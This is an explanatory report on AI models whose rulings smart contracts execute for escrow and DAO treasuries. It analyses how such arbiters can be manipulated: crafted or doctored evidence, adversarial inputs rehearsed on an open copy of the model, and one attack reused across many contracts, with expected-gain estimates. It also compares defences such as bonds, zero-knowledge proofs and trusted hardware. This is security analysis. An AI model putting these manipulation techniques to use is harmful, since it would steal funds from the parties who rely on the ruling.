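# Manipulating AI systems that issue binding rulings on blockchain contracts and constitutions

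## What it means for an AI to decide a contract on a blockchain

An AI arbiter is an AI model whose ruling a smart contract carries out without further human approval. The model reads an agreement in ordinary language and any accompanying evidence, then returns an answer such as "release" or "refund". The smart contract, a program on a blockchain, then moves the money. Companies have built or proposed such systems for freelance work, bets on future events, purchases by software agents and the treasuries of online organisations.

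AI judges are fast, and much of their appeal is their low cost. Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, the company's account of the AI-settled betting market it runs, compares them with human committees and with votes among token holders, such as those organised by the oracle service UMA. Gensyn considers committees slow, expensive and open to capture, and token votes too cumbersome for small questions. The drawback of AI judges is that nobody checks a ruling before the contract pays out. A ruling that the agreed text and the true facts do not support is a false verdict, and the contract executes it just as it would a sound one.

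### Why code alone cannot decide

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together. Each holds a copy, and all follow the same procedure for agreeing on new entries. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds and moves assets by its own rules. The computers that check the ledger rerun the program and must all get the same result, so the program can use only information already on the ledger. Often nobody can change the program later. Gensyn, for example, puts each of its markets in a separate contract that it cannot change after launch, though it can moderate what appears in its app.

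These properties suit escrow, in which a contract keeps money locked until some condition holds. The program can check a date or an incoming payment by itself, but information about anything else has to come from outside. GenLayer, a company building a blockchain whose contracts call AI models, says that ordinary smart contracts execute only simple machine instructions and have access only to what happens on the ledger. They depend on oracles, mechanisms that supply a smart contract with facts about the outside world. GenLayer sells a remedy for this problem, but few engineers would dispute its description.

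Oracles work well for prices because exchanges publish them. Other contracts depend on whether work meets a specification. For example, a client hires a developer to build a website and locks 100,000 dollars in escrow. The specification requires an online shop with a working checkout, pages that load within two seconds on a phone, and a design that is "professional and in keeping with the brand". The contract releases the money to the developer if an AI arbiter finds that the site meets the specification, and refunds the client otherwise.

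A programmer could write a test for the loading time, and an oracle could report the result. The checkout is harder to test because it may accept one bank's cards and reject another's, and someone has to decide whether that counts as working. No test exists for the design clause. The parties could substitute things that software can measure, such as the right colours and typeface, but an ugly site could still pass. *RFC: Procedure Manifests*, a proposal on the Ethereum Magicians developer forum, says that a data feed cannot be used to answer "was this good enough" because no authoritative source for the answer exists.

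Interpretation is a separate difficulty. Suppose the specification also promises "support for returning customers". The developer built saved logins, while the client expected a loyalty scheme. Both readings fit the words, and choosing between them requires context, such as the price, the earlier messages and what similar shops usually have. Code can only execute the reading its programmer wrote into it, so the programmer decides the question in advance, possibly without noticing that there was a choice to make.

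The same gap appears in organisations. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose treasury and rules run through smart contracts. Members typically vote with tokens, and a contract pays out when a proposal passes. Some DAOs and blockchain communities also adopt a constitution, a natural-language text that states what the group may and may not do. A smart contract can count the votes and check that a payment stays under a cap, but it cannot judge whether a request for conference sponsorship satisfies a clause such as "treasury funds may go only to work that benefits the protocol as a whole".

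In the constitutional counterpart of the website escrow, an AI reads a proposed treasury payment and decides whether the constitution permits it. The contract pays if the AI approves the payment and otherwise blocks it, even if the vote passed. While the website arbiter judges whether one person did what he promised another, the treasury arbiter judges what a whole group may do with its shared money, and its ruling binds members who took no part in the dispute.

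### One ruling, from agreement to payment

Arc, a blockchain from the payments company Circle, offers developers a sample application that closely resembles the website escrow. The client transfers USDC, Circle's dollar-pegged token, into a contract, and the freelancer uploads proof of the work. An OpenAI vision model, which can assess images, compares the submission with the agreed acceptance criteria, and the contract pays the freelancer or refunds the client. The sample has all the parts of such an escrow, but it is teaching material for programmers and isn't evidence that anyone has earned a fee this way. The stages for the website would look like this.

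| Stage | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The parties write the specification, choose the arbiter and lock the money | Client, developer, author of the contract code |
| Evidence | The developer submits the site; the client may object | Both parties, and anyone who controls a web page that the model reads |
| Prompt | Software joins instructions, specification and evidence into one text | Author of the instructions, operator of the software, and whoever supplied the evidence |
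| Model output | The model returns a judgment | The company that trained the model, and whoever runs it |
| Payment | A message tells the contract to release or refund | Whoever can send that message, and the author of the contract code |

In the website escrow, both sides accept the terms at the start. But on Delphi, Gensyn's market where people buy shares in the possible answers to a question, the market's creator alone picks the model and writes the prompt. Traders can only read both and decide whether to take part.

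The way evidence reaches the model affects who can influence the ruling. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, written for its test network, describes two routes. In the first, a commercial model on a company's servers looks up sources on the internet by itself, which gives some influence to whoever publishes or edits those sources. In the second, the market's creator retrieves the data by hand and adds it to the prompt, which concentrates the influence in one person. *Trusting Trust in the Age of AI*, an essay Miyara wrote with the blockchain company Chaos Labs, lists training data, retrieved documents and prompts as weak points and presents retrieval as the largest risk. Chaos Labs had an interest in that ranking because it was developing a search system to address the risk. The ranking is still plausible for questions about current events, where the answer lies outside the model's training.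 For the website, most of the evidence comes from the developer, who wants to be paid.

A prompt is the text the model receives. Gensyn gives market creators templates with slots for definitions, sources, decision criteria and edge cases. The creator fills these in before trading starts, and the data is added at the end when the market closes. The model therefore receives the instructions and the evidence as one continuous text, even though an impartial author may have written the instructions and someone with a stake in the outcome may have written the evidence. An honest but careless creator can also cause a wrong ruling. Gensyn reports that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement on its test network, though it gives no count of such cases.

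The model then answers. Gensyn concedes that when a commercial model runs on a company's servers, nobody else can rerun the settlement and be sure of an identical result, so traders have to trust the provider and the creator. A model can instead run inside Gensyn's reproducible software environment, which produces a receipt containing the model's name, the full prompt and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run and compare fingerprints. The receipt is a proof of execution, meaning evidence that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input.

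The check does not prove that the input is correct. Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether oil will pass 120 dollars. The creator looks up the price, finds 107 dollars and enters it, and the model outputs "no". If the creator had entered a different figure, by mistake or otherwise, the model would have used it and the check would still have succeeded. In the website escrow, a receipt could show that the model approved the screenshots it received, but someone else would have to check whether they came from the site that the client is getting.

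Designs differ in how they carry out the last step, turning a judgment into a payment. At Chaos Labs, as Miyara describes it, several AI agents produce a report, software converts it into a fixed machine-readable format, and a signed version goes to the contract. On Delphi's reproducible route, a person carries out this step. Gensyn's *Settling a Market* instructs the creator to paste in the receipt and then select the outcome that the model's response indicates. ERC-8183, a standard for escrow between software agents, allows only one blockchain address, the evaluator, to complete or reject a job. According to *RFC: Procedure Manifests*, the standard leaves how the evaluator decides entirely to whoever builds it, and a rejection is final.

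An address is only an account that a cryptographic key controls. The instructions sent from it may come from a model, a committee or one person, and the contract cannot detect which. In Arc's sample, the application's developer controls the escrow agent's wallet. Unless the contract adds a further check, whoever controls that wallet could presumably release the 100,000 dollars without consulting a model.

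### AI as the rules of the game

In a blog post of 30 January 2024, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sorted the uses of AI in blockchain systems into four roles. In the first, AI is a player in the game and takes part in a mechanism, for instance by trading, while the rules stay as people designed them. In the second, AI is an interface to the game and helps users understand what they are about to sign and avoid fraud. In the third, which is the role that matters for arbitration, AI is the rules of the game. In the fourth, AI is the objective, and people use a blockchain to build and maintain an AI system for other purposes.

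Buterin's definition of the third role is narrow. It covers blockchains, DAOs and similar mechanisms that call an AI directly, and AI judges are his example. For the website escrow this has an exact meaning. Write *s* for the specification, *e* for the evidence and *M* for the model. The contract's rule is then:

release the 100,000 dollars if *M*(*s*, *e*) = "meets the specification"; otherwise refund them.

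The model's output is a term in the contract's rule, so the contract cannot decide without *M*. A market that loses a trading bot, by contrast, still settles. Delphi uses AI in both roles. AI agents can trade there on the same terms as people, and other models settle the questions that the traders bet on.

According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024), Buterin saw the most immediate promise in AI players. He thought the hardest applications to get right were those that try to create a single, decentralised, trusted AI for other applications to rely on. He urged particular caution where the stakes are high. His reasoning was partly about whether outsiders can inspect the model.

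### Binding and advisory systems

Several arrangements resemble an AI arbiter without being one. The difference is who can still block the transfer after the model answers.

A model that drafts a recommendation for a human judge is advisory, even if the judge nearly always agrees, because the judge may refuse. In practice the distinction can be small, since someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day is not checking much. Delphi's creators enter the result by hand, but they are instructed to enter what the model found, which makes them clerks rather than judges. The model's ruling is therefore meant to be binding, though a creator could still enter the wrong result by mistake or dishonestly.

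An AI agent with a wallet can also move money on its own authority, and Circle offers wallets for such agents. But the agent spends its owner's money, so the owner bears the loss from a bad purchase. An AI arbiter allocates money that two other parties both claim, and both have agreed in advance to accept its ruling.

The closest comparison is an AI arbitrator in the legal sense. Two firms might agree to have a model settle their disputes by issuing an award. The award does not itself move any money, so if the loser does not pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce it. The court can decline, for instance because the loser had no proper chance to present its case. (Whether a court would recognise a model's award at all is a separate question.) That review comes before the loser's money moves. In the website escrow, the client handed over the money on the first day, so a client who believes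 the ruling is false has to pursue the developer afterwards, perhaps in another country and perhaps without knowing the developer's name.

### What exists in late 2026

There are few live uses. The clearest is Delphi, which opened on Gensyn's main network in April 2026 (CryptoNinjas, *Gensyn Mainnet Goes Live as Delphi AI Markets Launch*, 2026). *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, published in Forbes' Croatian edition in July 2026, describes limited use of GenLayer's technology, which runs a court for AI agents called Internet Court and has a photo-sharing platform as one customer. GenLayer Labs' chief executive gives a 10,000-dollar dispute as an example of a suitable case. Escrow for freelance work is mostly at the demonstration stage. *natural-language-agreements*, software from the developer Arkhai that lets an AI oracle judge escrow terms in plain language, has a public demo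 on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network where the tokens have no real value. Circle has also published a demonstration escrow for freelancers, and a developer could now run it with real dollars because Arc's main network opened in September 2026. The constitutional use still appears to be a proposal. GenLayer's founder told DL News that DAOs would call on its network for "subjective resolutions", but this is an ambition and falls short of a treasury that pays or refuses to pay based on a model's ruling.

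## How much a false verdict is worth to an attacker

AI arbiters have handled too little money for their losses to show what an attack typically earns, but a short calculation can estimate the incentive. Human voting offers a comparison, because token holders have for years settled disputed bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and some of them had a financial stake in the result.

### The expected gain

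Let *p* be the probability that an attack produces a false verdict and *V* the amount the attacker gains if it does. Let *C* be the cost of preparing the attack and *B* the bond, a deposit that the attacker loses if the attempt fails. The expected gain is:

*G* = *pV* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*B*

The attacker pays *C* whether or not the attack works, and loses *B* only when it fails.

In the website escrow example, the developer delivers a shop whose checkout does not work and crafts the submission so that the model approves it anyway. As an illustration, suppose the contract holds 100,000 dollars, preparation costs 5,000, the developer forfeits a 2,000 bond if the attack fails, and the chance of success is 30%. The expected gain is 30,000 − 5,000 − 1,400 = 23,600 dollars, so the attack is worth trying even though it usually fails.

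Setting *G* to zero gives the success rate at which the attack breaks even:

*p* = (*C* + *B*) / (*V* + *B*) = 7,000 / 102,000, or about 6.9%

A defence that cut the success rate, *p*, from 30% to 10% would still leave the attacker with an expected gain of 3,200 dollars. A larger bond helps, but the size needed to remove the expected profit depends heavily on *p*. A bond of about 35,700 dollars is enough at a 30% success rate, but it would take 850,000 dollars at 90% because the attacker would so rarely lose the bond.

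In a betting market, *V* depends on the price of the bet. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing outcome may trade near zero. An attacker can buy them, force the wrong result and redeem them at full value. At two cents a share, 2,000 dollars would buy 100,000 shares if enough holders were willing to sell, and those shares would pay 100,000 dollars after a false verdict.

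The formula leaves out the attacker's attitude to risk. A freelancer who cannot afford to lose 7,000 dollars may turn down a gamble that is profitable on average, while a group that runs many attacks can bear the losses from those that fail. The formula also leaves out legal punishment, which would add a cost equal to the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

### Using one attack many times

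Suppose the dispute is over 500 dollars and the bond is 10 dollars, with the other figures unchanged. One attack has an expected result of 150 − 5,000 − 7, a loss of 4,857 dollars, so it would not be worth preparing for that dispute alone.

But the attacker may be able to use the same material again. If a doctored screenshot misleads a model in one escrow, it may do so in others that use the same model and similar instructions. The attacker pays for preparation once and expects 143 dollars from each contract, so for *n* contracts:

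*G* = 143*n* − 5,000

A hundred contracts yield about 9,300 dollars, and the attack becomes profitable at the thirty-fifth contract. Liu and colleagues' model of human voting has a similar asymmetry. A coalition that corrupts several markets gains from each, but if it backed its votes in all of them with the same deposit, it can lose that deposit only once.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent. If every contract uses the same model and template, an attack will probably work on most of them or on hardly any. The average over a hundred contracts stays the same, but the attacker can try one and stop if the attack fails, having lost little more than the cost of preparation. In the extreme case where one result reveals all the others, the option to stop raises the expected gain to about 10,000 dollars.

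The attacker must be a party to each contract or hold a bet on it, since a false verdict in a stranger's escrow pays the stranger. Winning a hundred small commissions takes time and probably several identities. The attack must also stay undetected, because the operator can change the model or the instructions after noticing a pattern. The table shows how much these limits matter when *V* is 500 dollars, *B* is 10, *C* is 5,000 and *p* is 0.3.

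| Situation | Expected gain in dollars |
|---|---|
| One contract | −4,857 |
| 100 contracts | 9,300 |
| 100 contracts, each costing a further 50 dollars to enter | 4,300 |
| Up to 100 contracts, with a 2% chance at each use that the operator ends the scheme | about 1,200 |
| Up to 100 contracts, with a 5% chance at each use | about −2,160 |

Quick detection therefore deters attackers more than a modest entry cost does. An attacker could get around the first limit by selling the method to people who are already in disputes. At 60 dollars each, a hundred buyers would cover the 5,000 dollars of preparation, and each buyer would still expect to gain 83 dollars. No such trade in attacks on AI arbiters has come to light, and selling to a hundred strangers would make discovery more likely.

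### What a public blockchain adds

Public blockchains raise an attacker's expected gain because the contract pays immediately and the recipient may be pseudonymous, which brings the expected legal penalty close to zero. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) make both points about thefts that exploit faulty contract code. Both points apply equally to theft by false verdict, though less so when the attacker is a freelancer whose client knows his name.

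Contract balances are also public. An attacker can rank the targets by *V* and look for groups of contracts that rely on the same arbiter. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* describes the value in each application as effectively "a honeypot for attackers". GenLayer uses the point to sell its own design, but a company in this business has little reason to exaggerate the general danger of putting AI on a blockchain.

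Side bets can make a ruling worth far more than the contract it decides. Suppose people are betting on the outcome of the 500-dollar dispute. Shares that pay one dollar if the false verdict is issued sell for five cents, because few people expect it. The attacker buys 40,000 of them for 2,000 dollars. Success brings a profit of 38,500 dollars including the escrow, while failure loses the price of the shares and the bond. With *C* still at 5,000 dollars and *p* at 0.3, the expected gain from a single use is about 5,100 dollars. A bond set in proportion to the escrow would not stop this attack.

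People are more likely to bet on a ruling about a DAO's treasury than on one about a freelancer's website, because the treasury ruling can move the price of the DAO's token, which anyone can trade. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that token votes can fail when the outside payoff from a wrong result exceeds the money securing the vote. It also cites evidence consistent with traders moving the price of Bitcoin just before short-term bets on that price settled. Such a trader doesn't need the oracle to report a false price, because he has changed the price itself.

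### Whether AI tools are making attacks cheaper

The $5,000 preparation cost is an assumption, and nobody appears to have published a measured cost for attacking an AI arbiter. The closest evidence concerns AI agents that search contract code for flaws. Huang and colleagues argue that such agents can repeat the same search across many contracts at little extra cost, discarding failed attempts. They cite benchmarks from Anthropic and OpenAI in which agents found and exploited flaws in real contracts, some of them previously unknown. They also cite the security firm Halborn, which reported signs that an AI assistant played a part in the 2025 theft of more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading protocol.

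Their own experiment produced more modest results. Three AI agents examined 387 real contracts known to be vulnerable and correctly identified the underlying flaw in 23.5% of cases. When the researchers rearranged the contracts so that an agent had to piece the program together from several blockchain addresses, the figure fell to 6.6%. An attacker can still tolerate a low success rate when each attempt costs little and one success covers the cost of the failures.

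The result applies only in part to AI arbiters. Someone attacking contract code can test an attack on a private copy of the blockchain and see whether the money moves. Someone attacking an arbiter gets equally clear feedback only if he can run the same model with the same instructions. If he can, the trials are cheap. Liu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which AI agents completed web-search tasks for between a few cents and about 20 cents each, including search costs. If a trial ruling costs 20 cents, 5,000 dollars pays for 25,000 of them. Most of *C* is then the skilled labour of deciding what to try, which AI agents have begun to take over in the search for code flaws.

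Lower preparation costs matter most in small disputes. If the cost falls from 5,000 to 500 dollars, the attacker in the 500-dollar example needs four contracts instead of 35 to make a profit. If preparation costs 100 dollars, one contract is enough, with an expected profit of 43 dollars.

Cheaper AI also helps honest clients, who could pay a few cents to have another model test the checkout. Huang and colleagues doubt that it helps defenders of code as much as attackers. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while a defender has to verify every reported flaw, and many reports from AI tools are wrong. The imbalance should be smaller in an escrow, where the client has only one delivery to check. But checking protects the client only if he can object before the contract pays.

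### The record of human voters

Polymarket sends its disputed questions to UMA's token holders. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it stands. A challenger posts an equal bond, and the dispute can go to a vote weighted by token holdings. Ballots stay secret until voting ends, and voters in the minority pay a penalty. Polymarket is now rebuilding its contracts, but The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the new system can still use UMA, alongside Chainlink and other data sources.

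UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than an attacker could gain, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Controlling a vote takes 65% of the voting weight, so voters must together put up about 1.54 million dollars in tokens to make a one-million-dollar manipulation unprofitable. Liu and colleagues tested 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets and found 24 in which the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

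That is under 1% of the sample. The method probably overstates the gain, because it counts all the money still at stake in a market, which no single attacker could capture. But it also assumes that dishonest voters would lose their tokens. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so a dishonest majority would keep its tokens and lose money only if their price fell.

An attacker may not have to buy the vote if the voters have already bet on the outcome. Alexander Osipovich and Sam Kessler of the Wall Street Journal compared UMA votes with Polymarket accounts in a 2026 article that Mint republished. They linked at least 60% of the active voters over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the question being decided. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

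These figures show opportunity and motive, but not that any voter with a stake in the outcome changed a result, and one voter with a small bet may make no difference. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. A voter known as Scout, whom a vote-pooling service had removed from its committee over earlier manipulation allegations, denied wrongdoing but said he routinely bet on the disputes he voted on. He argued that voters without a bet spend five minutes at most on a question. His defence is self-serving, but it points to a real problem, because the people with the strongest reason to study the evidence often have a reason to misreport it.

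The clearest apparent error came in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. About seven million dollars had changed hands. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had announced no agreement. Someone had proposed "yes" as the outcome, others challenged it, and the token holders voted for "yes", so a trader who had bought at nine cents a share collected a dollar for each one.

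Many users blamed a large token holder. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* also quotes a pseudonymous user, Tenadome, who said the usual large voters ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared the penalty for voting with the minority. He described them as careless and said they did not trade on Polymarket. It is unclear from the public evidence which account is right. Either way, Polymarket's moderators refused to refund the losing traders.

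Traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. The Ukrainian president went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which the BBC and other outlets called a suit. UMA's voters disagreed, and the market settled as "no". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* compared the 242 million dollars traded on the question with the 95 million dollars that all UMA tokens were then worth. The comparison makes an attack look easier than it was, because trading volume includes the same share each time it changes hands and was therefore larger than the amount a false verdict could redirect.

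It is also uncertain whether the verdict was false. Bankless notes that an identical market in May had resolved to "no" after Zelensky wore a similar outfit, so the voters had a precedent. More than 90% of the voting weight opposed "yes" in all three rounds, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the claims of manipulation. Because the votes were so concentrated, this majority is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be among many equal voters. But the main fault was the question, which never defined a suit. Undefined terms still cause disputes over larger sums. In June 2026, traders were disputing whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement of "permanent" peace, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026).

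DL News credits UMA with resolving thousands of other disputes without incident, and Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. But the few contested questions can still involve large sums. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted $972 million of trading in disputed events.

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* argues that an AI arbiter would be harder to corrupt than an oracle's voters. A model owns no tokens and nobody can bribe it, so an attacker would have to corrupt its news sources or poison its training data far in advance, which the paper considers more costly and less certain to work than bribing voters. The Journal's findings support the point about tokens and bribery. The point about the difficulty of other attacks fits questions that major news outlets answer, but not the website escrow, where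 the developer himself hands the evidence to the model. Even in public markets the source may be weak, like the online war map that someone allegedly edited to win a bet.

The attacker's costs also grow differently under token voting than under a single AI arbiter. In UMA's design, the cost of corrupting a vote depends on the value of the tokens needed to control it, and Liu and colleagues propose requiring more tokens as the sum at stake rises. With a single AI arbiter, material that misleads it in a $500 dispute may work just as well in a million-dollar one. Unless the system adds a bond or another safeguard that grows with *V*, the attacker's costs stay the same as the prize rises.

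### Whether small disputes are safe

People often argue that an AI arbiter is safe for small sums, even if a determined attacker could fool it, because low-value disputes are not worth attacking. This assumes that attackers want a profit and that a working attack costs thousands of dollars to prepare, more than they could gain from a small dispute.

UMA's history gives the reply some support. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 of its past votes and found that 54% ended in the ruling "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Haste explains most of these cases better than fraud does. But UMA's record is weak evidence about small AI-settled contracts, because an attacker needs many tokens to control even a minor UMA vote.

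Each dispute need not repay the whole cost of preparing an attack on an AI arbiter. An attacker can reuse the same preparation against hundreds of standard contracts that share a model and a template, which is also the form in which AI arbitration is cheapest. The attacker would have to start afresh only for a one-off commission with unusual terms. Small losses may also take longer to detect, since a client who has lost 500 dollars has little reason to spend days investigating and may never meet the other victims. An operator who wants to know how attractive a target he runs should therefore add up the value of all the contracts that one successful attack could reach. For example, a hundred escrows of 500 dollars behind the same arbiter hold 50,000 dollars.

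## Whether the deciding model should be open or secret

An attacker can easily practice manipulating the arbiter's model only if he can run it himself. If the model is secret, he has to learn from live disputes or from whatever tests the operator allows. But the client then has to accept rulings from a model that no outsider has examined.

### Buterin's argument

Buterin's essay of January 2024 presents this as a dilemma for any blockchain system that lets an AI apply its rules. The argument has three premises:

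1. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot check how it works, so it is no better than a central operator.
2. If the model is open, an attacker can copy it, run it privately and refine an input until the model gives the wrong answer.
3. The attacker can then replay that input on the live system and get the same wrong answer.

If all three hold, neither an open nor a closed model is safe when a lot of money depends on its ruling.

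The premise about closed models contains two complaints. The first is that users cannot tell which model answered. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* objects that commercial models accessed over the internet can change without notice, and Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain*, warn that an oracle operator may query a cheaper model than the one requested and keep the difference. The second is that users cannot tell how the model decides, even when it is the right one. Cryptography can help with the first complaint but helps much less with the second. The comparison with a central operator also matters more to some users than to others. Two firms that would accept a named human arbitrator may not mind trusting a company, but they then have less reason to use a blockchain.

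The premise about open models assumes that a flaw exists, that the attacker can find it within his budget, and that he knows the instructions that surround his evidence. An attacker who has the weights can run cheap trials, and he can also calculate which changes to a submission make approval more likely instead of guessing. Experiments are needed to show how often such searches succeed.

The replay premise assumes that the live model receives the same input as the local copy. In the website escrow, the developer controls his own submission, *e*, but the live model may also read other material, *u*, such as the client's objection, a web page that has changed since the rehearsal, or the date. The developer has found a submission that works with his guess at *u*, but the contract will pay according to *M*(*s*, *e*, *u*) with the real *u*.

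The attacker can't know exactly what the client will write, but he can test his submission against many plausible objections. Suppose the model approves it in 150 of 200 tests. If the tests resemble what the client will write, his chance of success is about 75%. With the earlier figures of 100,000 dollars in escrow, 5,000 for preparation and a 2,000 bond, his expected gain is 75,000 − 5,000 − 500 = 69,500 dollars, where the 500 is the expected loss of the bond. Unpredictable input lowers this gain, but the attack remains profitable unless nearly all of his attempts fail.

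For a rehearsal on a copy to be reliable, the live system must also compute in the same way. Xian and colleagues found that commercial models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Gensyn's reproducible software removes this variation so that other people can check a ruling, but it also lets an attacker who can predict the full input know the ruling before he submits anything.

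### Hiding the weights and proving the run

Buterin anticipated the reply that the operator could keep the weights secret and publish a cryptographic proof that the promised model ran, along with evidence that it came from a reasonable training process. Attackers would then have no copy to practice on, and users could check which model had ruled without trusting the operator. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, proposes such a framework for owners who will not reveal their parameters.

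A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement would be that the model with a given fingerprint, when it read this specification and this evidence, returned "release". Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the components, which fit together as follows:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that he cannot later match to different weights.
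2. He converts the model's numbers to integers or a similar format, because the proof uses arithmetic in a finite field, where results wrap around at a large prime number.
3. He runs the model and records every intermediate value.
4. He proves that each operation in the record is correct.
5. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the input and the ruling.

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial. A prover who starts from a false total avoids detection only if one of the random numbers is a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. With polynomials of degree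 two and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, the chance of this over 20 rounds is at most 40/2²⁵⁴. For functions that are not sums, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of permitted pairs.

In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator proves each layer of the model separately, and hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input, so many machines can work on the proof at once. The verifier also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

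Users of such a proof don't have to trust the operator or a chip manufacturer, but they do have to trust that the software is correct. Xia and colleagues worked with a modified version of zkLLM, a proof system for language models, that still accepted a proof after someone changed the weights, because the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim. The fault was in the program, not the mathematics, but a contract that relied on that program would not have detected a substituted model.

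### What the proofs cost

Buterin put the overhead for a network's non-linear layers at about 200 times the ordinary computation and hoped that research would reduce it. More recent figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM on one complete layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. Proving took 341 times as long as ordinary computation for a text of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and 249 times as long for 2,048 tokens.

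zkLLM's developers reported 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. For a seven-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds, while Xia and colleagues' layer timings imply about 1,500 seconds. These two figures come from different versions of the code and different hardware, which may explain much of the gap.

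*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments, and calls the method impractical for production. That estimate is too pessimistic for an arbiter, because the operator can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, and a model that answers only "release" or "refund" may need a single pass. Proving one pass would take 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, which a client in a dispute over a website could wait. It would cost about 45 cents, assuming the graphics processor rents for two dollars an hour.

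The harder problem is the quality of the deciding model. A 2,048-token limit leaves little room for a specification, screenshots and an objection, and if the model writes out its reasoning before ruling, the proof must cover the whole text. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves entire answers at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 when many machines share the work. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. But the versions tested have only 124 million and 270 million parameters, and few people would let either decide a 100,000-dollar dispute. When Xia and colleagues tried a seven-billion-parameter model on the same system, it failed in every configuration.

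The start-up Attestable claims far better performance, reporting 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100 processor. If that is right, cost is no longer a serious obstacle for models of this size. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the consultancy noze's review of the launch in August 2026, found that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test. Attestable itself describes the results as alpha-stage.

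Faster checks exist, but they weaken the guarantee or the secrecy. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals selected values from it. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. However, the proof must include the weights for the selected values, because the client holds only a commitment to the model. Over many disputes, these disclosures could reveal a substantial part of a model that the operator wanted to hide.

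### Trusted hardware and repeated runs

Trusted hardware replaces most of the mathematics with a signature from a chip. The processor loads the model into an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It computes a hash of the software in that area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. A ruling signed from inside the isolated area then counts as the output of that software. To keep the weights secret, a separate server can hold their decryption key and release it only after the hash matches. noze describes such a scheme, which Anthropic published in 2025 as an early research sketch.

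This shows that particular software ran on a particular kind of chip, provided that the manufacturer is honest and the isolation works. Nvidia says the H100's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters for an arbiter because the operator physically controls the machine and may have a stake in a large ruling. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes using trusted hardware for a quick provisional result, with a period for challenges and occasional zero-knowledge spot-checks in case the hardware leaks or fails. In simulations that involved no live disputes, the combination kept 99% of the throughput of a centralised service and added seven cents to the cost of a query.

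In Gensyn's system for challenge-based re-execution, several providers run the same model on the same input, without a special chip or a full proof. The ruling stands if their answers agree. Otherwise, they compare intermediate results until they find the first operation on which they differ, and a referee repeats only that operation to see who was wrong. If they halve the disputed part each time, a run of a million operations takes about 20 comparisons. The method needs at least one honest provider, and each additional provider has to pay for a full run.

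It also needs machines that produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round decimals, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Gensyn makes different processors perform such operations in the same order. The greater difficulty for a secret arbiter is that every provider must have the model's weights. A provider who is also a party to disputes could practise on the model for as long as they liked, and on a network that anyone may join, an attacker could become a provider to do this.

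| Method | What it shows | What users rely on | Cost | Who can see the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this output from this input | Cryptography and correct software | 249–341 times ordinary computation for one layer, as Xia and colleagues measured | The operator |
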